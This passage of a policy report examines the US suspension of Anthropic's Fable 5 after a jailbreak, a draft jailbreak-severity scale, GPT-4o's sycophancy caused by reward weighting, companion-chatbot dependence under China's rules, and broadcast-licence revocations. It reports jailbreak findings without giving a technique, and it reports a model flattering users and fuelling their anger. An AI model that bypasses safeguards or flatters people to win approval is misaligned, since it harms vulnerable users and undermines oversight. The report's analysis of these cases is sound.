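Anthropic reports that CAISI later tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with an order based on the assumption that the old safeguards had failed. CAISI may have changed its mind after longer testing, or it may have thought that even strong safeguards were not enough for this model. Outsiders can't know the explanation without CAISI's report.

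### Looking for an independent view

Anthropic had a lot to lose because it had confidentially filed to go public and its newest product was offline. Its account therefore needs outside support, but there is only a little.

Katie Moussouris, who founded the cybersecurity company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. Her assessment is the closest thing to a public outside review, but Anthropic chose her as the reviewer. Fortune (2026) reports that she also found the jailbreak easy to carry out, so her favourable verdict rested on the low value of what it unlocked.

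More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, so Anthropic's view was common among people who defend computer systems. But most of them had probably not read Amazon's report, and many wanted a useful tool back.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5 on testing by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's testers developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days they had extended it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic says no tester found a universal jailbreak. This is compatible with AISI's result, but skilled testers still needed only days to get past at least some of the safeguards. CNAS treats the severity of Amazon's finding as unresolved.

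### What other models already allowed

Anthropic's best evidence comes from giving the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

The reasoning is that a ban can prevent only the harm that depends on the banned system. If an attacker can get the same answer from GPT-5.5, switching off Fable 5 delays the attacker by a few minutes. The argument is stronger when the alternative is Kimi, a Chinese model, because an American export control cannot keep it from China's military.

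But the comparison covers only what the jailbroken model produced in Amazon's report. Those vulnerabilities were simple and already known, so a weaker model could be expected to find them too, and the comparison doesn't show what jailbroken Fable 5 could do on harder problems. A proper test would use the same technique on difficult, unfamiliar code and compare the results with those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Anthropic would be right if jailbroken Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8, and officials would be right if it came close to Mythos 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but neither side has published such a test.

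Arguing from what rivals allow has other limits. A stronger model may find the same flaw faster, more cheaply or with fewer false leads, which matters to someone scanning thousands of programs. If each company may release something slightly more capable than its competitors already offer, the small increases can add up to a large one that nobody assessed. A government could also accept the comparison and restrict all the models. Officials did not do that in June. One told Axios that only models at the level of Mythos or above concerned them, so their case depended on the jailbreak giving access to abilities well beyond those in the published comparison.

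### The partial return

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The permission covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Reddie's *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* (2026). In his new letter, Lutnick cited "significant progress" in talks with the company, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

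The product with fewer safeguards thus came back first. This is understandable, because vetting users can partly replace a filter. A bank's security team that uses Mythos 5 to examine the bank's own code needs the same abilities that Fable 5 blocks for unvetted users.

It is unclear why Mythos 5 had to go offline at all. Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's filters, but Mythos 5 had been limited to trusted partners from the start. A list like the one of 26 June would have been less restrictive two weeks earlier, at least for American partners. The government might answer that it needed time to check who was on Anthropic's list.

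A narrower fix was also possible for Fable 5. For two weeks, Anthropic could have set its filters to send nearly all requests about software vulnerabilities to Opus 4.8, while people kept using Fable 5 for letters, lessons and most programming. Security professionals would have lost a lot, but less than they lost in the shutdown. There is no report that either side proposed this on 12 June.

Nobody seems to have measured the harm from the shutdown. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a customer, told a court that losing access was making its business less viable. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, concluded that the order hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans. The loss was probably small for people who used Fable 5 for everyday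 questions, since other good chatbots were available. It was larger for companies that had built the model into their products.

### What replaced the ban

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore Fable 5 the next day. The main technical change was the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic expects the answer to lack the detail an attacker would need.

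How much the new filter improves safety depends on whose account of the jailbreak is right. Opus 4.8, which answers the requests it blocks, was among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so on Anthropic's account the filter withholds almost nothing. The filter improves safety much more if the jailbreak could also have unlocked the abilities officials feared.

Anthropic has not published how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris complained on Luta Security's website of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". Users whose requests are blocked still get an answer from a weaker model. For most people, that is a far smaller loss than 19 days without Fable 5, but it has no end date.

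Anthropic also made promises. Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, lists three: to detect and address security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for current and future models. Anthropic's own version is more detailed:

- Government testers get earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
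- Anthropic investigates significant jailbreaks quickly, reports them to the government and shares the new safeguards for testing.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint research.
- It works towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Most of these are useful for deciding whether a filter is enough. If the government had held good test results in June, it could have checked Amazon's claim against them. The promise about future releases is more troubling, because it gave officials influence over products that had not yet shown any fault. A June executive order had set up only voluntary pre-release testing. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

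### Was it an export at all?

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. It can impose such controls on one company by letter, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs.

The difficulty is that a chatbot's user never receives the model. Someone in Paris sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets text back. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules and had said that potential access to technology was not, by itself, a release. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did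 not cover it.

The government could reply with Rozenshtein's suggestion that some answers could themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained the information needed to build a cyber weapon. That argument would support blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign access would need proof that the filters could not block them. The government could also argue that a foreign company might copy a model's abilities by asking it millions of questions and training on the answers.

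Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June, arguing that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court had little time to decide whether the order was authorised. Constitutional objections aside, an emergency power with such uncertain limits is a poor basis for withdrawing a widely used product.

### Scoring a jailbreak

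When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a common way to rate jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale, which Anthropic described in a later post, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores.

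- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- Breadth: how many kinds of target or attack it works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill with AI someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A published one gets the full score.

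If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the calculated level, for example because no quick fix exists, but may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because any scanner now finds the flaw.

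In a hypothetical universal jailbreak, a short passage of text added to any request bypasses all of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The model then writes working attacks on hospital networks that no other public model could produce, and small changes to the passage's wording defeat every new filter. The ratings below are illustrative.

| | June finding, as Anthropic describes it | June finding, as officials describe it | Universal jailbreak, known to one trusted team | Universal jailbreak, posted online |
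|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None | High | Very high | Very high |
| Breadth | Low | High | Very high | Very high |
| Ease of weaponisation | Fairly high | High | Very high | Very high |
| Discoverability | High | High | Very low | Very high |
| Severity | CJS-0 | Near the top | High | Critical |
| Sensible response | Improve the filter | Suspend Fable 5 until a filter works | Narrow access and set a short deadline | Suspend Fable 5 at once |

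The June dispute is almost entirely about capability gain. Even if both sides agreed that the technique was simple and easy to find, they could still place it at opposite ends of the scale. An independent test of capability gain would have been more useful than all the phone calls of 12 June.

A jailbreak's breadth alone does not seem to justify a recall. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS, yet the model was still widely available in June. A reasonable threshold would require a large capability gain across many tasks, a technique that attackers have or will probably soon get, and no filter that can block it in time. Even then, the case is for suspending only Fable 5. Mythos 5 could stay available to its vetted users, who already have those abilities.

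The four criteria measure how bad a jailbreak is but not whether anyone can fix it, which decides between a filter and a ban. The draft treats the lack of a quick fix only as an optional reason to raise the severity level, and it doesn't tie any level to withdrawal. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin "preliminary mitigations" immediately. CNAS proposes similar criteria and also lists possible responses, ranging from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities to cutting off public access.

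As of early December 2026, the framework still appears to be the early draft that Anthropic published in the summer, with no timetable for a final version. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the software industry has long used to rate ordinary flaws. The draft names no independent body to settle a disputed score, so a provider could rate a jailbreak of its own product at zero while a government rated it critical, as more or less happened in June. Adam Gleave, whose nonprofit FAR.AI tests models for many developers, describes the same problem in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. He says developers listen to reports but dispute how severe the findings are and decide alone how quickly to fix them.

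## GPT-4o and China's companion chatbots: harm that builds up over many replies

Amazon's researchers had found particular requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards, so Anthropic knew what its new filter had to block. But some harms don't come from any particular request. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are sending him coded messages, and it answers that he is right to trust his instincts. One such reply does little damage, but three months of them may help turn his suspicion into a delusion. A reviewer who read any single reply might find nothing to block.

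Flattery and emotional dependence can also build up over many replies. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users. In the summer of 2026, three big Chinese technology companies removed user-created AI companions from their chatbot apps as new rules on emotional dependence took effect.

### An update that flattered users

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, almost a year after the model was added to ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that its replies were aimed too much at pleasing users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

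The problem came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that this new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

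An invented example shows how changing how much each signal counts can do this. An honest answer scores 9 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins 8.2 to 6.6. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins 7.5 to 7, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's pre-launch tests missed the problem. None of them measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, whereas here the user was the possible victim. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the trial and went ahead, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

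The trial was very unlikely to find this kind of harm. Someone who enjoys a flattering answer can press thumbs-up immediately, but any damage to their judgement or friendships may take months to appear. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI repaired GPT-4o quickly. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI still had an older version that behaved better, it did not have to cut off ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. The company also promised to let personality and behaviour problems block future launches, even when it could not measure them precisely.

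### The lawsuits concern more than the April update

Restoring the older version of GPT-4o removed the worst flattery, but plaintiffs in several later lawsuits allege that the model was dangerous more generally. On 6 November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits in California on behalf of six adults and one minor, four of whom had died by suicide. According to the website Remember Who Did What, which summarises an Associated Press report, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was excessively agreeable and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings.

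More suits against OpenAI followed in 2026. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, describes a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight American states sued the company the same week.

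These are allegations, and causation will be hard to prove. A person who is becoming ill may use a chatbot more because of the illness. The chat logs record the model's replies, but they can't show what would have happened to that person without the chatbot.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. It reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move tasks such as brainstorming to a new model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It did not say in that source why it had first removed the model.

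OpenAI also tried a narrower measure than removing GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) quotes a post saying that ChatGPT may switch to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, when a conversation turns to sensitive or emotional topics. People could therefore keep GPT-4o for most purposes and get another model for the conversations that worried OpenAI most, but users attached to GPT-4o often wanted it for those same conversations.

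OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had improved in personality and creative work, that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models let it concentrate on those most people use. It did not give safety as a reason. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that outside developers could still build products on the retired models, which suggests that the company did not think GPT-4o too dangerous to offer. The lawsuits may also have influenced the decision.

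The 0.1 per cent figure makes the loss look smaller than it was. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1 per cent could be several hundred thousand people. The figure also doesn't measure how much the model mattered to each of them.

### What China's rules require

China's government has treated dependence as a harm in its own right. Its Interim Measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, cover AI that imitates a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and teaching tools that do not offer such interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the main duties:

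- A provider may not pander to users in ways that make them dependent or damage their real relationships, and may not design a service to replace human contact.
- It must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and show a warning to anyone with signs of dependence that they are talking to an AI.
- If a user seems likely to attempt suicide, it must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
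- It may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and needs a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14.
- It must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones.

Adults may still have AI companions under these rules. The measures encourage companies to extend such services to the elderly and other groups who need support, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026). Regulators usually begin with a warning and an order to correct the fault. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service. The highest fine is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000.

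### The companies chose removal

Tencent removed the section for user-built agents from its Yuanbao app on 30 June. Alibaba disabled human-like and user-created agents in Qwen on 10 July, and ByteDance did the same in Doubao on 15 July. These agents were characters with a fixed personality and style of speech, ranging from tutors to boyfriends. The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone* puts Doubao at 382 million monthly users in May and Qwen at 167 million. Nobody has published how many of them had a companion, but ByteDance counted more than 8 million agents on Doubao in 2024, when the app was far smaller.

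Each company removed a feature but kept its general assistant online. For someone who used Doubao mainly to talk to one character, the effect was much the same as a ban.

The measures did not require these removals. According to Lv's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (2026), ByteDance and Alibaba both cited uncertainty about the rules, because regulators had not yet released detailed standards. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) describes Alibaba's removal as lasting until the company could work out how to comply. Doubao's notice, quoted in The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China’s new rules bite* (2026), mentioned only "product function adjustments".

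ByteDance sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, which kept running. This is the best evidence that the companies had a choice. The three companies probably did not want to risk their main products over a side feature. The fines are trivial for companies of this size, but an order to suspend Doubao would not be. Officials may have pressed the companies in private, as Chinese regulators sometimes do, though no such order is public.

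Moving people to Maoxiang may not have protected them much. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* found that Maoxiang's privacy policy said only that the app "may" require age verification. Minors can also register with an adult's phone number or identity card. Turning on the mode for minors leaves just four characters, all teachers or homework helpers. Smaller companion apps also kept running, so some users may have moved to services that regulators watch less closely.

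Users argued that if the aim was to protect children, the companies could have done something narrower, by checking identities or charging for access. That would have satisfied the ban on virtual partners for minors, but not the duty to avoid making adults dependent.

### Doubts about the government's motives

Many Chinese users suspect that the government wants them to have more children. In *‘I still miss him’*, Fu (2026) reports that Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told the Associated Press that officials ban any app that keeps women too engaged to give birth. The suspicion is understandable, because China's population is falling and a government that wants more marriages might well dislike AI boyfriends.

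The direct evidence suggests motives other than concern about births. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) gives emotional dependence as the official reason, and experts told Fu that suicides among young American users had probably worried regulators. The rules also apply to men and elderly people, and they encourage some kinds of companionship. They ban content that subverts the state or offends socialist values, so protecting mental health is not their only purpose. Concern about births may have played a part, but nobody has produced a document or official statement that shows it.

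### Does heavy use cause dependence?

Xinhua also cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20 per cent said they wanted to chat only with AI. The figure is alarming, but it cannot show whether AI had made these children less interested in other people or whether they were already lonely.

In a better study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

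Participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to see other people less, whichever version they had. But the researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. The randomised comparisons, which are more reliable, gave mixed results. Compared with open-ended conversations, for instance, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence.

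A related paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), covers the same trial and an automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional exchanges. If the harm is concentrated in that group, a measure aimed at heavy emotional use could address most of it without affecting most users.

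Four weeks is a short time to look for a harm that builds up slowly. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, an American app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, and the analysis linked this to less contact with other people. The result held when the researchers left out the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots. However, nearly two-thirds of users did not take the second survey, and the researchers could only partly correct for that. People also chose how much to use the app, so a divorce or illness might have led to both more chatting and lower well-being.

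Some studies have also found benefits. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, texting an AI companion every day helped less than texting a randomly assigned person. College students who used a wellness companion for six weeks reported better well-being than those who didn't.

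These findings are compatible, because a companion may make someone less lonely on a given evening and still, over a year, take up time they would otherwise have spent with friends. The present evidence gives good reason to worry about some heavy users, but it doesn't show that companions harm most users. None of these studies was designed to measure delusions, the harm at the centre of several lawsuits.

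### What a filter can and cannot catch

A filter that scores one reply at a time will miss most of this harm. "I'm always here for you" is a kind thing to say to someone after a bad day, but it can add to the harm when the user has been lonely for a year and is in their thousandth conversation with the chatbot. The sentence gets the same score in both cases, so no cutoff can block one and allow the other.

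But a provider can also run a classifier over a whole conversation or several months of an account's history, looking for signs such as longer hours of use, talk of dropping friends, or a model that agrees more and more with a strange belief. China more or less requires this by obliging providers to detect dependence. So although ordinary output filters cannot catch cumulative harm, broader monitoring might.

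It is hard to know how to act on the result. Suppose 1 per cent of a million users are dependent, and a detector finds 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It flags 8,000 dependent users and 49,500 others, so only about one flagged person in seven is dependent. That is accurate enough for a pop-up that suggests a break, but not for closing someone's account. Even this level of accuracy requires the provider to analyse very private conversations.

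### Retraining, time limits and age limits

Retraining deals with the cause, because it changes how the model behaves in every conversation. It is a good remedy for flattery, since hardly anyone needs a chatbot that agrees with bad ideas. But the retrained model has to be tested over long conversations, because it may disagree politely in its first reply and give in by the fiftieth. Dependence is harder to train away, because people can become attached to a model that is honest, patient and always available, and training it to be colder would also take away what helps them.

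Time limits are simple but crude. China's reminder comes after two hours of continuous use, so someone who talks to a companion for 90 minutes three times a day may never see it. According to Just Security, California requires a break reminder every three hours, but only for known minors. A reminder also leaves the decision to the user, who may be least able to stop. A hard limit would be more effective, but Fang and colleagues point out that high usage alone cannot explain the effects of chatbot use. Such a limit would interrupt a novelist working on a long draft as well as someone who has stopped seeing friends.

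Age limits restrict a whole group of users. On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for people under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit gradually. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making stories and videos with characters. The company was facing lawsuits over harm to minors. Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026), in a Fudan University report on AI companions, treat one of these, *Garcia v. Character.AI*, as a landmark in the American debate. In explaining its decision, Character.AI said that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even if its content controls worked perfectly.

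This applies the argument about filters to children, and for them it is persuasive. They are more likely to form strong attachments, and the law already limits much of what companies may sell them. But age limits are hard to enforce. A People's Daily commentary on Huanqiu's website says companies' restrictions on minors are often a formality that young users can easily get round, and Replika's age checks in Italy had similar gaps. Age limits also don't protect adults, who made up six of the seven people in the November 2025 lawsuits against OpenAI.

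Removing a companion feature affects all users of the service that removes it, but they can still turn to other services. Someone who loses a companion on Doubao may call a friend or open another app the same evening. Zhang (2026), in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, argues that policymakers should also support people who look to AI for comfort.

### What removal costs attached users

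When users depend on a companion chatbot, removing it becomes both more tempting and more harmful, because the people a regulator most wants to protect lose the most when the companion disappears. Li Linlin, 24, told Fu that she exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. Some people had modelled characters on dead relatives, so in a sense they lost the person twice. But some parents were relieved that their young children could no longer use these companions.

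Users of GPT-4o reacted in much the same way. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) records posts about grief and betrayal after the model's removal, including one that called it "traumatic". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found similar feelings among Japanese users, one of whom had "cried all morning". These posts show that some people were distressed, but not how many or for how long, since people who didn't mind or soon got over it had little reason to post. No study seems to have measured users' mental health before and after a forced withdrawal.

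The companies differed in how much warning they gave and what they left behind.

| Withdrawal | Notice | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None reported | GPT-5, then GPT-4o again for paying users |
| Open-ended chat for minors on Character.AI, November 2025 | 27 days, with a daily limit | Stories and other features |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | Newer models with adjustable warmth |
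| User-built agents in Qwen, July 2026 | 6 days | No access to old conversations |
| User-built agents in Doubao, July 2026 | 12 days | Old conversations, readable until 15 October |

China's rules call for better treatment than Qwen's users received. They require companies to give advance notice of a closure where possible, without saying how much, and to let users copy their chat records. The provision on chat records gives users a right to take at least their conversations with them, although The Next Web reported that the rules give people no right to take their data. The provision does not require a company to make a character work in another app, which is what many users wanted.

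A gentler way would be to stop people from creating new companions and let adults keep their existing ones for some months, with an export tool and a shrinking daily limit. South Korea did something similar when it stopped new downloads of DeepSeek but let existing users continue. New users would lose little, because they have no attachment yet. But the most dependent people would stay exposed the longest, so this approach would be wrong for a model that was actively encouraging suicide or delusions. It fits ordinary dependence much better, because a few more months probably add little harm, while a sudden loss may add a lot.

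Giving users' grief too much weight is also risky. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If strong attachment were enough to stop a withdrawal, a company could protect its product by making users dependent on it. Users' distress is therefore a better reason to withdraw a harmful companion slowly than to leave it in place.

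## Broadcasters that lost their licences

A single slanted news bulletin, like a single flattering reply from a chatbot, does little harm, but years of slanted bulletins on a national channel may affect an election. Broadcasting regulators have long experience of this kind of cumulative harm. They usually decide what to do about a programme that broke the rules separately from whether its broadcaster should stay on air.

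In Britain, Moldova and many other countries, a television channel needs a licence, which comes with conditions such as accurate and balanced news. Revoking the licence is like banning a whole AI system, because the channel loses its films and cookery programmes along with the news bulletins that caused the complaints.

### From a warning to revocation

Regulators usually work up a ladder of sanctions. Moldova's Audiovisual Code of 2006 had five steps, which the country's regulator generally applied in this order:

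1. a public warning
2. a fine
3. a ban on carrying advertisements for a set period
4. a temporary suspension of the licence
5. revocation.

The regulator could revoke a licence only after trying the other sanctions, and only for a recurrent and serious violation. The first draft of the Code had three steps. Experts from the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, suggested adding the advertising ban and the suspension.

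Britain's scale of sanctions for cable and satellite channels has fewer steps. Ofcom's *Decision by the Broadcasting Sanctions Committee* says that Ofcom can order a channel to broadcast a correction or not to repeat a programme. It can fine the channel up to £250,000 or 5 per cent of its qualifying revenue, whichever is greater. It can also revoke the channel's licence.

Each step gives the channel a chance to change. If it doesn't, the regulator has evidence that a milder measure failed, which the third step of the proportionality test requires.

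### NIT's eleven sanctions

The leading European case on revoking a broadcaster's licence is *NIT S.R.L. v. the Republic of Moldova*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2022. NIT was one of five Moldovan channels with national coverage and reached about a quarter of the audience. It supported the Communist party, which lost power in 2009 and became the only opposition party in parliament.

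Under the Code, a channel that gave one party airtime to promote its views had to give other parties airtime too. News had to be accurate and undistorted, and coverage of a conflict had to draw on several sources. Between 2009 and 2011 the regulator sanctioned NIT eleven times, nearly always for breaking these rules.

| Sanction | Times imposed | Later annulled by Moldovan courts |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | 3 | 0 |
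| Fine of about €330 | 4 | 1 |
| Advertising ban of three or five days | 3 | 2 |
| Licence suspension of five days | 1 | 0 |

The regulator used most of its escalating sanctions against NIT within five weeks in 2011. It warned the channel on 18 May, fined it on 27 May, banned its advertisements on 3 June and suspended its licence on 24 June. It then waited nine months before monitoring the main news bulletins of all five national channels and a radio station for five days.

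In those five days NIT spent 92 minutes on the governing alliance, and all but eight seconds of that was negative. It spent 41 minutes on the Communists, of which 44 seconds were negative. On 5 April 2012 the regulator voted seven to one to revoke the licence, and NIT was off the air within a day.

### Why the court upheld the revocation

The court found, by fourteen votes to three, that Moldova had not violated NIT's freedom of expression. It did not treat any one broadcast as dangerous enough to justify closing the channel. NIT's bulletins had called government leaders criminals and compared one of them to Hitler, but the court seriously doubted that this amounted to incitement or threatened national security.

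The court relied instead on NIT's record of eleven sanctions in three years for the same or similar breaches. NIT had not changed, and in the court's view this defiance entitled the regulator to use its heaviest sanction.

Several other facts made the revocation easier to defend. NIT could still publish its programmes online, and did so until the end of 2014. It could apply for a new licence after a year. It could also challenge the revocation in court and ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, although the Moldovan courts refused to suspend it. Parliament had appointed six of the regulator's nine members before the government changed in 2009, which weakened the claim of political bias.

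The figure of eleven sanctions somewhat overstates Moldova's case, because it includes three that national courts had annulled on procedural grounds. The regulator cited only six when it revoked the licence. Six or eight would probably have been enough to show persistence, but a bigger weakness is that the fines were so small. The three fines that were not annulled came to about €1,000 in total, very little for a national channel. The Code limited how much the regulator could fine, so nobody knows whether a substantial fine would have changed NIT's bulletins.

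The three dissenting judges agreed that NIT was biased and that there might have been good reasons to revoke its licence. They objected to how the regulator went about it, and proposed minimum conditions for revoking a licence over political balance:

- The regulator has found sustained bias over an extended period.
- It has applied increasingly heavy sanctions and then given a final warning.
- The channel can quickly ask a court to suspend the revocation before it takes effect, unless there is a serious and imminent threat to a major state interest such as national security.

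The dissenters thought five days of monitoring was too short, since one week's politics could skew the result. NIT received the monitoring report three days before the meeting, with no warning that it might lose its licence. The dissenters also pointed out that NIT seemed to be the only national channel that gave prominence to the opposition, so closing it to protect balance left Moldovan television as a whole less balanced.

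The dissenters' case for a final warning is convincing, because the regulator had already waited nine months and a few more weeks of slanted bulletins would hardly have mattered.

### Press TV and CGTN: the wrong licence holder

Ofcom has revoked the licences of three well-known state-backed news channels. All three had broken its content rules, but those breaches were not the formal ground for any of the revocations.

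In 2009 Press TV, Iran's English-language news channel, broadcast an interview with the journalist Maziar Bahari, filmed in an Iranian prison without Bahari's consent. Ofcom found this unfair and an invasion of privacy, and fined the channel £100,000. Ofcom had already found the channel in breach of its impartiality rules three times. In May 2011, days after Ofcom sent Press TV its finding on the interview, the channel showed the prison footage again.

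Press TV therefore seemed to be facing escalating penalties. But during the hearing on the fine, the London company that held the licence made statements suggesting that a company in Tehran had editorial control, according to Advanced Television's *Ofcom revokes Press TV licence* (2012). Under British law, the licence holder must have general control over which programmes the channel shows. Ofcom said Press TV could comply by moving editorial control to Britain or transferring the licence to Iran, the New Statesman (2012) reported. Press TV did not reply or pay the fine.

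Ofcom revoked Press TV's licence on 20 January 2012. The legal ground was the lack of general control, according to the statement quoted in Digital TV Europe's *Press TV loses UK licence* (2012). The BBC's *Iran's Press TV loses UK licence* reports that the channel called the decision "a clear example of censorship".

CGTN, a Chinese state news channel, lost its licence on 4 February 2021 for a similar reason. Ofcom's *Notice of revocation of Licence Number TLCS000575 held by Star China Media* explains that the licence holder, Star China Media, only distributed the channel in Britain, and that another company, CGTNC, chose the programmes. Both companies accepted this.

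CGTNC applied to take over the licence, but British law bars bodies with mainly political aims and the companies they control from holding one. The state broadcaster CCTV owned CGTNC, and Ofcom concluded that the Chinese Communist Party ultimately controlled CCTV. CGTNC denied that it was disqualified but declined to supply further information that Ofcom requested. By then, CGTNC and the existing licence holder had had ten months to comply with the licensing rules.

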